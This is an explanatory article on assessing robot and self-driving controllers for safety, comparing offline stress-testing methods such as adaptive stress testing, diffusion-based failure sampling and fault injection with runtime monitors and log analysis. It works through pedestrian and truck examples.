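# Offline stress tests and runtime monitors in the safety assessment of robot controllers

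## What is being assessed, and what separates an offline test from an online check?

Safety assessment of a robot controller aims to determine whether a robot will move safely around people. The controller is the whole decision-making system that turns sensor data into motion in a robot such as a factory arm, delivery robot or automated car. Engineers can assess it before release with a stress test, which searches for conditions under which the controller fails. They can also use a runtime monitor, which checks the controller while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention.

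Terminology varies between authors. A talk at the programming conference JuliaCon (2025) used "stress testing" as another name for the safety validation of autonomous systems, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats failure search and runtime monitoring within one framework. The survey *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) divides methods into online and offline ones, but its offline methods train a robot before deployment, whereas a stress test searches for failures in an existing controller without changing it.

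### One cycle of the controller

A self-driving car is travelling along a street at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A pedestrian is standing at the kerb ahead, and the car's controller has to determine whether to slow down.

The cycle begins when cameras and other sensors take measurements, which perception software turns into an estimate of where the pedestrian is and how they are moving. That estimate is always slightly old and never complete, because sensors run at different rates with different noise and delay, as the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out. The predictor then forecasts where the pedestrian will go, using a model of how a person will act, called a human model. In this case, the human model predicts that the pedestrian will wait. The planner uses that forecast to choose the car's motion, and here it holds speed. Low-level control converts the plan into throttle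 and steering commands, the car moves forward, and the sensors take their next measurements.

*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) expresses the two middle steps mathematically. The predictor is a probability distribution $P(a^H \mid a^R, s, C)$ over people's future actions $a^H$, given the robot's intended actions $a^R$, the present state $s$ of everyone involved, and a context $C$ such as the street map. The planner is a function $a^R = \pi(s, P, C)$. The forecast and the plan therefore depend on each other. The robot repeats the calculation as new observations arrive, so a better forecast can replace a wrong one in the next cycle if there is time.

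Some controllers have no separate predictor to inspect. A learned policy is a neural network that maps observations, and sometimes instructions, directly to actions, and anything it has learned about pedestrians is encoded in its weights. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that failures are hard to localise when engineers optimise the whole system jointly. An assessor can still judge what the car did at the kerb, but may struggle to establish what such a controller predicted the pedestrian would do.

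How much a wrong expectation matters depends on the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose the brakes take hold 0.3 s after the pedestrian's first step and slow the car at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car covers 10 × 0.3 = 3 m during the delay. Braking from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, here 100/10 = 10 m, so the car needs 13 m in total. Braking is therefore enough if the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, but not if the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, even if the next forecast is perfect.

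The 0.3 s is the sum of several delays. Gao and colleagues divide the path from sensor to actuator into sensing, preprocessing, inference, queueing, communication and actuation, and they warn that rare delays matter even when the average is low. If a single cycle took 0.6 s, the stopping distance would increase by 3 m to 16 m. Gao and colleagues also require that a mobile robot stop within free space despite tracking error, the difference between its commanded and actual motion. The 13 m stopping distance includes no margin for this error.

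### Why a recording cannot stand in for the pedestrian

The pedestrian is watching the car too. If the car slows, they may take this as an invitation and step off the kerb, but if it keeps its speed, they will probably stay where they are. Engineers call this a closed loop because the car's action changes the behaviour it was forecasting, and the changed behaviour feeds into the next cycle.

Suppose that a test team has a recording of a human driver who passed this kerb at 10 m/s while the pedestrian waited. In an open-loop test, the team feeds the recorded sensor data to the controller and compares its plan with what the driver did. A controller that would have braked scores badly, though braking may have been sensible, while one that would have held its speed scores well and may do so without detecting the pedestrian. Guan and colleagues cite work showing that some driving models do well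 in open-loop tests by relying on the car's own speed and position rather than on camera images. The test also doesn't show how the pedestrian would have reacted if the car had driven differently. And because the controller is only ever tested in situations that the human driver reached, the team never sees what its own small mistakes would lead to. *CriticalScenes* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous driving scenes, notes that a plan that looks reasonable compared with the log may behave differently once the car replans repeatedly in a scene that responds to it.

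Gao and colleagues report a comparison of the two kinds of test from SIMPLER, a simulation project for robot arms, covering six saved versions of robot policies and three categories of task. Low error on recorded actions was a weak guide to success on the real robot, with an average correlation of 0.308, while a closed-loop simulator whose images matched the real scene reached 0.924. The recorded-action figure is based on only 25 demonstrations sampled from the training data, so the exact gap should not carry much weight. But nobody in those tasks was reacting to the robot, and a person's reactions would add another source of error to a test based on recordings.

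Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the simulation responds to the controller. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, a simulator generates the tested car's observations, so the car's movements affect what it observes later. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. This keeps their movements realistic and the test repeatable, but a recorded pedestrian will walk along the same line at the same pace even if the car has stopped across it. Other benchmarks use simulated road users that respond to the car according to hand-written rules. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these rules with learned models, which were more realistic and more varied in its experiments.

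*Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how a scripted encounter can fail to occur once the tested car responds. Suppose a pedestrian is timed to step out when the car is expected to be 15 m away. If the car slows early, it will be farther away at that moment, so the danger never arises and the test records a pass for an encounter that did not take place. The paper proposes continuously adjusting the other road users so that the intended encounter stays possible, and scoring separately whether the encounter occurred and how the car behaved in it.

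Recordings are still useful because they are cheap and contain real people. But they cannot show how those people would have reacted if the car had driven differently. A simulator that generates these reactions must contain its own human model, so the result of a closed-loop test depends on two human models, one in the car and one controlling the simulated pedestrian.

### A wrong forecast can be harmless

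An assessor can ask whether the human model is accurate or whether the robot behaves well when using it, and the answers often differ. Nakamura and colleagues describe three driving scenes in which the predictor is wrong. In the first, it expects parked cars to turn, but the error doesn't affect the robot's behavior because its best course is the same either way. In the second, it expects a stranded truck to move off, and the robot collides. In the third, it expects nearby cars to change lane, and the robot drives inefficiently. All three are component errors, meaning errors in one part of the controller, but only the second and third lead to system-level failures, meaning errors that make the robot itself behave badly.

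The same pattern appeared on hardware, with a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal near a walking person. In one run, the robot wrongly predicted that the person would walk straight ahead, but it still reached its goal. In another, it wrongly predicted that the person would block the goal, drove straight on, and collided with them.

The forecast that a pedestrian at the kerb "will wait" can be wrong in several ways. If the pedestrian turns and walks away along the pavement, the human model has failed, but the car was still right to hold its speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is 40 m away, the car detects the movement in a later cycle and has ample room to stop. If they step out when it is 10 m away, the car cannot stop in time. The forecast is the same in all three cases, and a forecast accuracy score would barely distinguish stepping out at 40 m from stepping out at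 10 m.

This is why Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should reason about the competence of the whole robot rather than the accuracy of its learned parts in isolation. Accuracy scores can draw attention to the wrong errors. In one simulated scene that Nakamura and colleagues examined, most of the measured forecast error came from repeated predictions that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

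Component checks are still worth keeping for two reasons. First, the outcome of an encounter is unknown until it ends, and a forecast that has begun to diverge from what the pedestrian is doing may be the only early sign of trouble. Second, a bad outcome does not by itself show that the human model was wrong, since a planner can make a poor choice with a good forecast. Nakamura and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the planner does the best it can with the forecasts it receives, but an assessor of a real car cannot assume that.

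### Evidence about a class, judgement about a case

A stress test varies disturbances, meaning anything the test changes to provoke a failure, such as sensor noise or another person's movement. In the kerb example, a team might simulate thousands of approaches in which the pedestrian steps out at different moments and speeds while the camera image gets noisier, with a search algorithm choosing which combinations to try next. The test produces evidence about a class of situations, either a collection of encounters that end in a collision or an estimate of how often such encounters occur. Gao and colleagues note that all such findings depend on the simulator's dynamics and its model of the disturbances. These findings also don't show whether the pedestrian now standing 30 m ahead is about to move.

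The runtime monitor has to answer that question. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, which deals with the formal branch of monitoring, explains that the method analyses a single execution, so it covers little of what the system might do but can give very precise information about that run. A monitor in the car might check a rule, a physical limit or the agreement between forecast and observation. In each case, it must reach a judgement about the present encounter before the encounter is over, whereas an offline stress test can run overnight.

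An alarm protects people only if it leads to a fallback, which is an action such as braking, stopping or handing over to a person. A monitor that can itself change or replace the controller's command is called a safety filter. The fallback has to suit the machine. Stopping is a reasonable default for a car at low speed, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, as Gao and colleagues point out.

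Monitors make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alarm in an interaction that would have gone well. A missed failure is a failure that the monitor flags too late or not at all. Whether an alarm is too late depends on its lead time, the time between the alarm and the harm it warns of. If the car's monitor raises an alarm when the pedestrian is already in the road 8 m ahead, the failure still counts as missed, because the fallback needs 13 m. Many monitors compute a risk score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures, usually earlier, but tends to produce more false alarms.

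False alarms are hard to count. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm, the car brakes, and the pedestrian never leaves the kerb. The alarm may have been false, or the pedestrian may have been about to step out and stopped on seeing the car brake. Gao and colleagues caution that an alarm isn't false just because the intervention that followed it succeeded. An engineer can't rerun the encounter on the street, but can do so in simulation with the fallback switched off, assuming the simulated pedestrian behaves like a real one.

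Both methods are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone. Its engineers may train its vision on daytime images and then fly it at night, or use its pedestrian detector in a country with more pedestrians. Its actuators may also wear, so that the same command gradually produces a different motion. Similarly, a car stress-tested against simulated adults meets a distribution shift when it first passes a primary school, and the test results do not automatically extend to children.

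A monitor at least observes the children as they are, but its thresholds usually come from earlier data, and Sinha and colleagues warn that confidence measures are hard to keep accurate under a shift. They add that a model can also do badly without any shift, on rare inputs that its training set barely covered. Checking for unfamiliar conditions is therefore different from checking for likely failure.

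### Deployment logs

The analysis of deployment logs, the records a robot keeps of what it sensed and did, falls between the stress test and the monitor. It runs offline, with no deadline, over as many encounters as the robot has stored. Logs from real operation show how people respond to the robot itself, which no simulator fully provides. In a thesis on monitoring autonomous systems such as drones, Schirmer (2026) develops algorithms that apply monitoring to log files after the run has ended, including one that splits the record into segments.

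The main advantage of analysing a log offline is hindsight. The car had to guess whether the pedestrian at the kerb would wait, but the log records what the pedestrian did. Nakamura and colleagues use this to find the encounters in which a wrong forecast led to a poor decision. Their measure, called regret, compares the robot's action with the best one available in retrospect. The comparison holds other people's recorded movements fixed, so, like other tests on recordings, it can't show whether the pedestrian would have done the same if the car had braked. A log can also be wrong about what happened. When the robot's perception loses track of a person, that person is missing from the log too, and the analysis may flag the wrong encounters.

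A log does not include collisions that have not happened yet, so it cannot replace the search for them. But it can provide data for a live check. Paudel describes a system, published by Gurău and colleagues in 2018, that recorded how well a robot detected pedestrians at each place it visited. When the robot returned to a place, the system used that record to decide whether to let it drive itself or have a person take over.

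## How does an offline stress test search for failures?

A test team has to produce collisions in simulation to find them before they happen on the road. The simplest way is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws disturbances at random, runs the encounter and records the outcome. For the car at the kerb, each run might use a new sequence of errors in the pedestrian's measured position. The program only supplies inputs and records what the car does, so the method works on a black box, a controller whose inner workings are secret or too complex to analyse.

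Random simulation works poorly on a good controller because it becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measured how many runs random simulation needs to find failures in several simple problems. A rule-based car crossing an intersection, with noise in its measurements of another vehicle, failed about once in 5,000 runs. A simulated lunar lander failed about once in 1.8 million. Collecting roughly 1,000 of the lander's failures took 2 billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

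Rare failures also make it hard to learn from past tests. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, note that safe runs can outnumber failures by more than a million to one in the data used to train a failure predictor. A predictor that labelled every run safe would then be right almost every time but would never find a failure.

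### What the search is looking for

A stress test needs a disturbance model, written $p(x)$, which gives the probability of each sequence of disturbances $x$. Engineers build it from data or expert judgement. The ideal output of the search is the distribution of disturbances given that a failure occurs:

$$p^\star(x \mid \text{failure}) \propto \mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\; p(x)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]$ equals 1 if the sequence makes the controller fail and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying by it removes every safe sequence and leaves the failures in proportion to how often they would occur.

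Suppose the pedestrian stays on the kerb in 99% of encounters. In 0.9% they step out when the car is 30 m away, in 0.08% when it is 12 m away, and in 0.02% when it is 6 m away. The car needs 13 m to stop, so only the last two cases, which make up 0.1% of encounters, end in a collision. Given a collision, there is therefore an 80% chance that the pedestrian stepped out at 12 m and a 20% chance that it was at 6 m.

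Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In this example, a search for any failure could stop at either distance, while a search for the most likely failure should return 12 m. A method that samples the whole failure distribution should return both distances, with 12 m appearing four times as often as the other. The three methods below have different goals, so their results are not directly comparable.

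### Falsification: making the safety margin smaller

Falsification searches for any disturbance that makes the controller break a stated requirement. Each run is scored by its margin, which is how close the controller came to breaking the requirement, instead of by pass or fail. This lets the search distinguish runs that nearly failed from runs that passed easily.

Suppose the car is required to always stay at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian. The margin is the smallest separation during the run minus 0.5 m. If the car comes within 3 m in one run and 0.7 m in another, the margins are 2.5 m and 0.2 m. Both runs pass, but the second is a better starting point. The search slightly changes the disturbances in that run, simulates it again, and repeats this until the margin falls below zero.

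For more complicated requirements, engineers often use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. It converts each requirement into a margin called robustness. If a condition must always hold, its robustness is the smallest margin during the run. If two conditions must both hold, their combined robustness is the lower of their two values.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The search chooses seven throttle values and three brake values, and the simulator interpolates between them. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 in that period and a robustness of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 and a robustness of −0.21,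 so the search has found a violation.

Robustness can be difficult to minimise because it depends on the worst moment of a run, and a small change in the disturbances can change which moment that is. Most tools therefore use optimisation methods that don't need a gradient, which is a formula for how robustness changes with each input. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead had a large language model propose each input based on the names of the signals and the results of earlier runs. Their method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six, it typically found a violation in its first simulation. Signal names such as "throttle" and "speed" make it easy to guess an input that would break a speed limit, but names may help much less when the search has to choose hundreds of separate sensor errors.

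Another way to run fewer simulations is to reuse runs that nearly failed. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that does this for driving software. Foresee searches a collision-free simulation for moments when another road user came close to the car's path, then reruns a short segment around each one with small changes, such as a different vehicle model or steering angle. In experiments covering 34,416 simulations, it found 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129% more than choosing moments at random. Naziri and colleagues consider the changed scenes realistic because they stay within the simulator's limits, but those limits may allow steering movements that drivers almost never make.

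Testers can also use a learned failure predictor to choose which simulations to run. Yang and colleagues train one on a stand-in controller, then update it as results arrive from the controller under test. They draw most of the new tests from situations that the predictor rates as dangerous, and a fixed share at random from the ordinary distribution of situations. The stand-in may fail in different situations from the controller under test, so without the random tests, a region that the predictor wrongly rated as safe might never be tested.

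Falsification has a more basic weakness when the disturbances include other road users. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe that a search can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the robot's lane too late for the robot to avoid a crash. The safety margin in such a case is very low, but engineers may learn little from it about what to fix.

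### Adaptive stress testing: rewarding likely collisions

Adaptive stress testing, or AST, addresses this by searching for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the program acts as an adversary. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves the encounter forward, and the program receives a reward. The version in Lee and colleagues uses this reward:

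$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed reward for causing a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how close a safe run came to failing, so the learner makes progress before it finds its first collision. In the last line, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the chosen disturbance $x_t$ in the current state $s_t$, and its logarithm is lower for less likely disturbances.

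The probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of the probabilities at each step, but a reinforcement learner adds up its rewards. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and maximising that sum also maximises the probability of the sequence.

Suppose two three-step sequences both end with the car hitting the pedestrian. In the first, the pedestrian drifts gradually into the car's path, with step probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.1, and their natural logarithms add up to −2.3. In the second, the pedestrian walks normally and then leaps at the car, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. Their product is about 0.0008, and their logarithms add up to −7.1. Both sequences earn $R_E$, so the learner favors the gradual drift because its logarithms have the higher sum.

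The gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large. Otherwise the learner could get a higher reward by choosing ordinary disturbances and letting the run end safely. The reward also ignores how severe a failure is, so once the learner can cause a collision, further training aims only to make the collision more likely.

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system then under development by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Because they had only a compiled program with hidden internal state, they let the learner choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the learner could return to any earlier point by replaying them. The learner found near mid-air collisions, which they reported to the development team. They also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and looks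 for cases in which only one fails, which can show whether a software update has introduced a new weakness.

#### The car at the crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 11 m/s. The learner controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. The car followed a simple driving rule that ignored anyone not yet in the road.

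When the pedestrian started 4 m from the middle of the near lane, the learner barely had to intervene to cause a collision. The car reacted only after the pedestrian had left the kerb, so it hit someone who simply kept walking. Koren and colleagues attribute this collision to the car and suggest that it should also take account of people who have not yet left the kerb. When the pedestrian started 2 m away, the learner had to turn them towards the car to cause a collision. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for this collision and conclude that it gives the car's designers nothing to improve.

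Both collisions counted as successes for the search because any collision met the test's definition of failure. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal rule for assigning blame. The next section covers the separate problem of how the simulated pedestrian should behave.

The number of simulator steps also depended on the learning algorithm. A neural network needed about 800,000 steps in both the 2 m and 4 m cases. A method that builds a tree of possible disturbances needed 491 million in the 2 m case and 1.85 million in the easier 4 m case.

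#### What the most likely failure leaves out

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. The failure AST finds provides this limit only if the search has reached the global maximum, and they acknowledge that it can stop at a local one. The limit also applies only to individual failures. If there are 10,000 other ways to fail, each a tenth as likely as the one AST found, together they are 1,000 times as likely. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies the tendency to converge on a single failure as the main drawback of falsification methods, among which it includes AST.

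### Diffusion-based failure sampling: learning the whole distribution

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) aims to produce many different failures in proportion to their likelihood. It uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network also used to generate images. During training, the method gradually adds random noise to training examples and the network learns to reverse the process, so that it can later produce new examples from pure noise. In DiFS, the examples are sequences of disturbances, and the network also receives a number that specifies how small the safety margin should be.

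A model can't learn to produce failures if its training data contains none, so DiFS approaches them in stages. The procedure in Delecki and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of disturbance sequences from $p(x)$, simulate each one and record its safety margin.
2. Train the diffusion model on the whole batch, and set a threshold that separates its least safe share, such as the lowest half.
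3. Ask the model for new sequences with margins between the current threshold and failure, then simulate them to find their actual margins.
4. Lower the threshold to match the least safe share of the new batch, add the new runs to the data, and retrain on every sequence below the previous threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

In the least safe half of the first batch of runs, the car might come within 8 m of the pedestrian at the kerb. A model trained on the whole batch, but set to generate encounters closer than 8 m, might produce a second batch in which the car comes within 4 m in half the runs. After being retrained on the less safe runs, the model might produce a third batch in which the car comes within 1 m in half of them. Each new batch provides examples that would have been very rare in the one before.

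Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with AST on five problems. For each problem, they had already collected about 1,000 real failures by random simulation. Their measures included the failure rate, which is the share of sequences generated after training that caused a failure, and coverage, which is the share of real failures with at least one generated failure close to them. On the lunar lander, AST had the higher failure rate, at 91% against 67% for DiFS, but its failures covered only 3% of the real ones, compared with 88% for DiFS. The lander can drift off its pad to the left or to the right, and a search for a single best answer gains little from exploring both.

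The cross-entropy method, a simpler alternative, repeatedly fits a standard probability distribution to the least safe samples, but it produced no failures on the lander. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a similar difference when searching for sensor errors that cause driving collisions. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of the common kinds and too many of a rare kind. The diffusion model matched the real failures more closely, although at most 21.34% of its samples led to a collision.

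Coverage is hard to calculate for a good controller because it requires a large set of real failures from random simulation, which engineers lack.

### A commercial truck planner under test

Most of the controllers in these experiments were simple, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested AST and DiFS on the planner of a commercial automated truck. The study was a collaboration between Stanford University and Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The planner generates possible paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules, and then refines it for safety and comfort. It also has separate safety overrides.

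In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At every time step, the simulation adds an error to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance:

$$\sigma_x = 0.02x + 1 \qquad\qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625y + 0.2$$

Here $x$ is the distance along the road and $y$ the distance across it. For a vehicle 50 m ahead and 4 m to the side, the standard deviation is 2 m along the road and 0.225 m across it.

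Warner and colleagues treat these values as the worst accuracy that a safety specification would allow, and did not fit them to a real sensor. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This argument is weaker for errors that persist. The model scores the error at each step separately, so it rates a long run of errors in the same direction as extremely unlikely. But a badly calibrated sensor could misplace a vehicle by 1 m for several seconds without exceeding the permitted error size.

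Random simulation of the commercial planner produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took just over 26 hours. A standard academic driver model, tested the same way, collided in 40.1% of its runs. Success on academic models therefore hadn't shown whether the search methods would work on a commercial planner.

AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation shown here. The log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all the errors in a run, so a value closer to zero means a more likely sequence of errors.

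| | Random simulation | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability | not applicable | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared relative speed at collision | not applicable | 164.75 | 115.21 |
| Computing cost per collision | not applicable | $0.023 | $0.518 |

The DiFS rate of 3.0% corresponds to nine collisions in 300 runs. Warner and colleagues emphasise that both methods found failures within 300 runs, but the comparison should also include the 1,000 training runs. For AST, they also tried 15 combinations of settings for 300 runs each, or about 4,500 runs. Even counting these extra runs, finding any collision was an advance on random simulation.

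#### Why 94.6% is not the better result

The AST collision rate measures how reliably a trained adversary that chooses the sensor errors can crash the truck, not how often the truck would crash on the road. The rate also depends heavily on the settings. When Warner and colleagues raised the fixed penalty for a collision-free run from 500 to 10,000, the collision rate rose from 45% to 96%. The average log-probability fell from −2,465 to −5,360, which means the learner caused more collisions by using less plausible errors.

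In the final evaluation, the AST collisions had an average log-probability about 1,380 lower than the DiFS collisions, which is an enormous ratio in probability. The exact size of the gap means little because the totals also depend on how long each run lasted, but the AST failures clearly required a far more unusual sequence of errors. The noise in the DiFS failures was about as likely as the noise in ordinary random runs, so an engineer deciding what to fix first would learn more from the nine DiFS collisions.

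Warner and colleagues report that the failures AST found also followed a similar pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. When they reused the trained adversary with the cut-in distance 5 m longer and 5 m shorter, all 100 runs at each distance ended in a collision. They take this as evidence that the failure pattern generalises, but noise strong enough to cause a crash whatever the exact spacing could also explain the result.

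The evidence that DiFS found more varied failures is weaker. Random simulation produced no collisions, so there was no set of real failures from which to calculate coverage, and nine collisions are too few to show how many kinds of failure exist. Most of the evidence that DiFS finds varied failures comes from earlier experiments, such as the lunar lander.

#### Could the truck have braked?

Warner and colleagues examined the 300 DiFS runs with two standard measures of danger. The first, time to collision, is the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. The second is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision. If a truck is closing on a vehicle at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 m, the time to collision is 1 s and the required deceleration is 10²/(2 × 10) = 5 m/s². At a gap of 5 m, the required deceleration is 10 m/s².

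They counted a run as a near miss if the time to collision fell below 1.5 s without contact, and found ten such runs in addition to the nine collisions. They set the braking limit at 7 m/s², based on the truck's peak capability. In four of the collisions, the required deceleration exceeded this limit, so they classified those as unavoidable. They classified the other five as planner failures because the required deceleration never exceeded the limit, so harder braking could have prevented the crash.

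The label "unavoidable" means that at some point before impact braking could no longer help, but an earlier decision might have prevented the collision. In the other five cases, the planner was working from false positions, so engineers could reasonably blame perception as well.

On average, time to collision crossed its threshold 2.24 s before impact, while required deceleration crossed its threshold only 0.23 s before. The kerb car's brakes need 0.3 s to take hold, so the second warning would come too late for the car to start braking. This is expected, because the required-deceleration threshold marks the point at which braking is no longer enough to avoid a collision. Both averages come from very few collisions, and the study did not test how often either measure would raise a false alarm.

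### Turning many collisions into a few patterns

An engineer can't tell what went wrong from a list of several hundred noise sequences, so Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for common patterns in 300 failures from AST. This technique finds components, the main ways in which the examples differ from their average. Each noise sequence can then be approximated by the average plus a few components, each multiplied by some amount.

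They used a clustering algorithm to sort the results into three groups of similar sequences. They then reversed the calculation to obtain one representative noise sequence for each group, which they called an "eigenfailure". The truck collided every time they applied these eigenfailures to the original scenario and similar ones.

The largest values in the analysis appeared just before the collision, which suggests that the truck was most sensitive to sensor errors then. Errors across the road followed much the same pattern in every failure, while errors along the road varied more. Warner and colleagues conclude that the errors along the road had the greater effect on the outcome.

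The three patterns are only a partial summary, since the first three components explained just 40% of the variation in the data. The patterns also reflect how the adversary searches. The collision required a leftward error, but AST first added an unnecessary rightward one. An engineer who attributed the rightward error to a weakness of the truck would be mistaken. Warner and colleagues say the same analysis could be applied to DiFS failures, but they did not report doing so. They also have not tested whether the patterns would cause failures on a real truck.

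### Injecting perception errors directly

The noise model in the truck study could only misplace a vehicle that the truck had already detected, not remove it or add one that wasn't there. Fault injection covers such cases by introducing chosen types of error and measuring their effects.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the information passed from a simulated car's perception system to its planner. The method needs no model of a particular camera or detection network because it changes only what the planner receives. The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way passed in front of it. They ran the simulation 8,695 times with ordinary sensor uncertainty and 9,661 times with the possibility that one of six additional types of error could occur.

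Overall, the added errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, from a starting level of about 1 in 100. They also reduced the average minimum distance to the nearest vehicle from 8.62 m to 7.02 m. The six types differed considerably:

| Injected error | Odds of collision relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missing a vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region on one side | 4.92 |
| Rotated view of vehicle positions | 2.52 |
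| Seeing a vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Delay of about 0.29 s or 0.58 s | 1.81 |
| Wrong distance to vehicles | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Missing a vehicle was the most dangerous error. Wrong distance was the only error type without a clear effect on collisions, though it reduced the minimum distance. It was also the type closest to the position noise in the truck study. The two studies used very different controllers, so this ranking may not apply to the truck, but it suggests that a search limited to position noise could miss some of the most harmful perception errors.

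The multipliers also depend on how often the errors occurred in the experiment. Nascimento and colleagues set the probability of an error at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. In half of the test conditions, a single random draw at the start decided whether the error would be present for the whole run. With those probabilities, about 82% of such runs would have contained no injected error, but they still counted towards the results. An error that does occur is therefore likely to have a larger effect than the table suggests.

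Fault injection also lacks the disturbance model $p(x)$ that AST and DiFS use to rank failures by likelihood. It can show that missing a vehicle is dangerous for this planner, but engineers need data from real sensors to know how often such misses occur.

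## How can a robot be stress-tested against human behaviour?

Engineers can measure a sensor's errors and estimate how often each one occurs. They have no comparable model of everything a pedestrian might do, so it is harder to decide which simulated behaviour makes a fair test.

Lee and colleagues observed that a search can almost always find some failure, so the test has to limit what the simulated person can do. But a test reveals little if the simulated pedestrian behaves exactly as people do in the controller's training data, because the controller has already learned to handle that behaviour. Adaptive stress testing favours likely disturbances, but it needs a probability for each one, which engineers rarely have for human actions.

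Limiting the size of a change to human behaviour doesn't ensure that the result is realistic. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, point out that a robot may fail after a small change that no real person would make, yet cope with much larger natural ones. For example, walking at half the usual speed is a large change but ordinary for a pedestrian, whereas tiny twitches timed to confuse the robot's predictor are a smaller change but unnatural.

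### Trading harm against naturalness

He and colleagues treat the test as a constrained problem. Let $\pi_R$ be the robot's controller, $\pi_H$ the normal human model and $\pi'_H$ an altered one. The robot earns a reward $R$, which is high when it does its task well and avoids harm. The search looks for the altered person who leaves the robot with the least reward while staying close to normal:

$$\min_{\pi'_H} R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H) \le \delta$$

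Here $D$ measures how far the altered behaviour departs from normal behaviour, and $\delta$ is the largest departure the tester allows. Nobody knows the right value of $\delta$ for people, so He and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a penalty of adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi'_H} \left[ -R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H) \right]$$

Suppose the simulated pedestrian has only three options, with these invented values:

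| Pedestrian's behaviour | $R$ | $D$ | Score at $\lambda = 0$ | Score at $\lambda = 20$ | Score at $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the kerb | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Steps out without looking | 40 | 1 | −40 | −60 | −140 |
| Leaps at the car | 0 | 5 | 0 | −100 | −500 |

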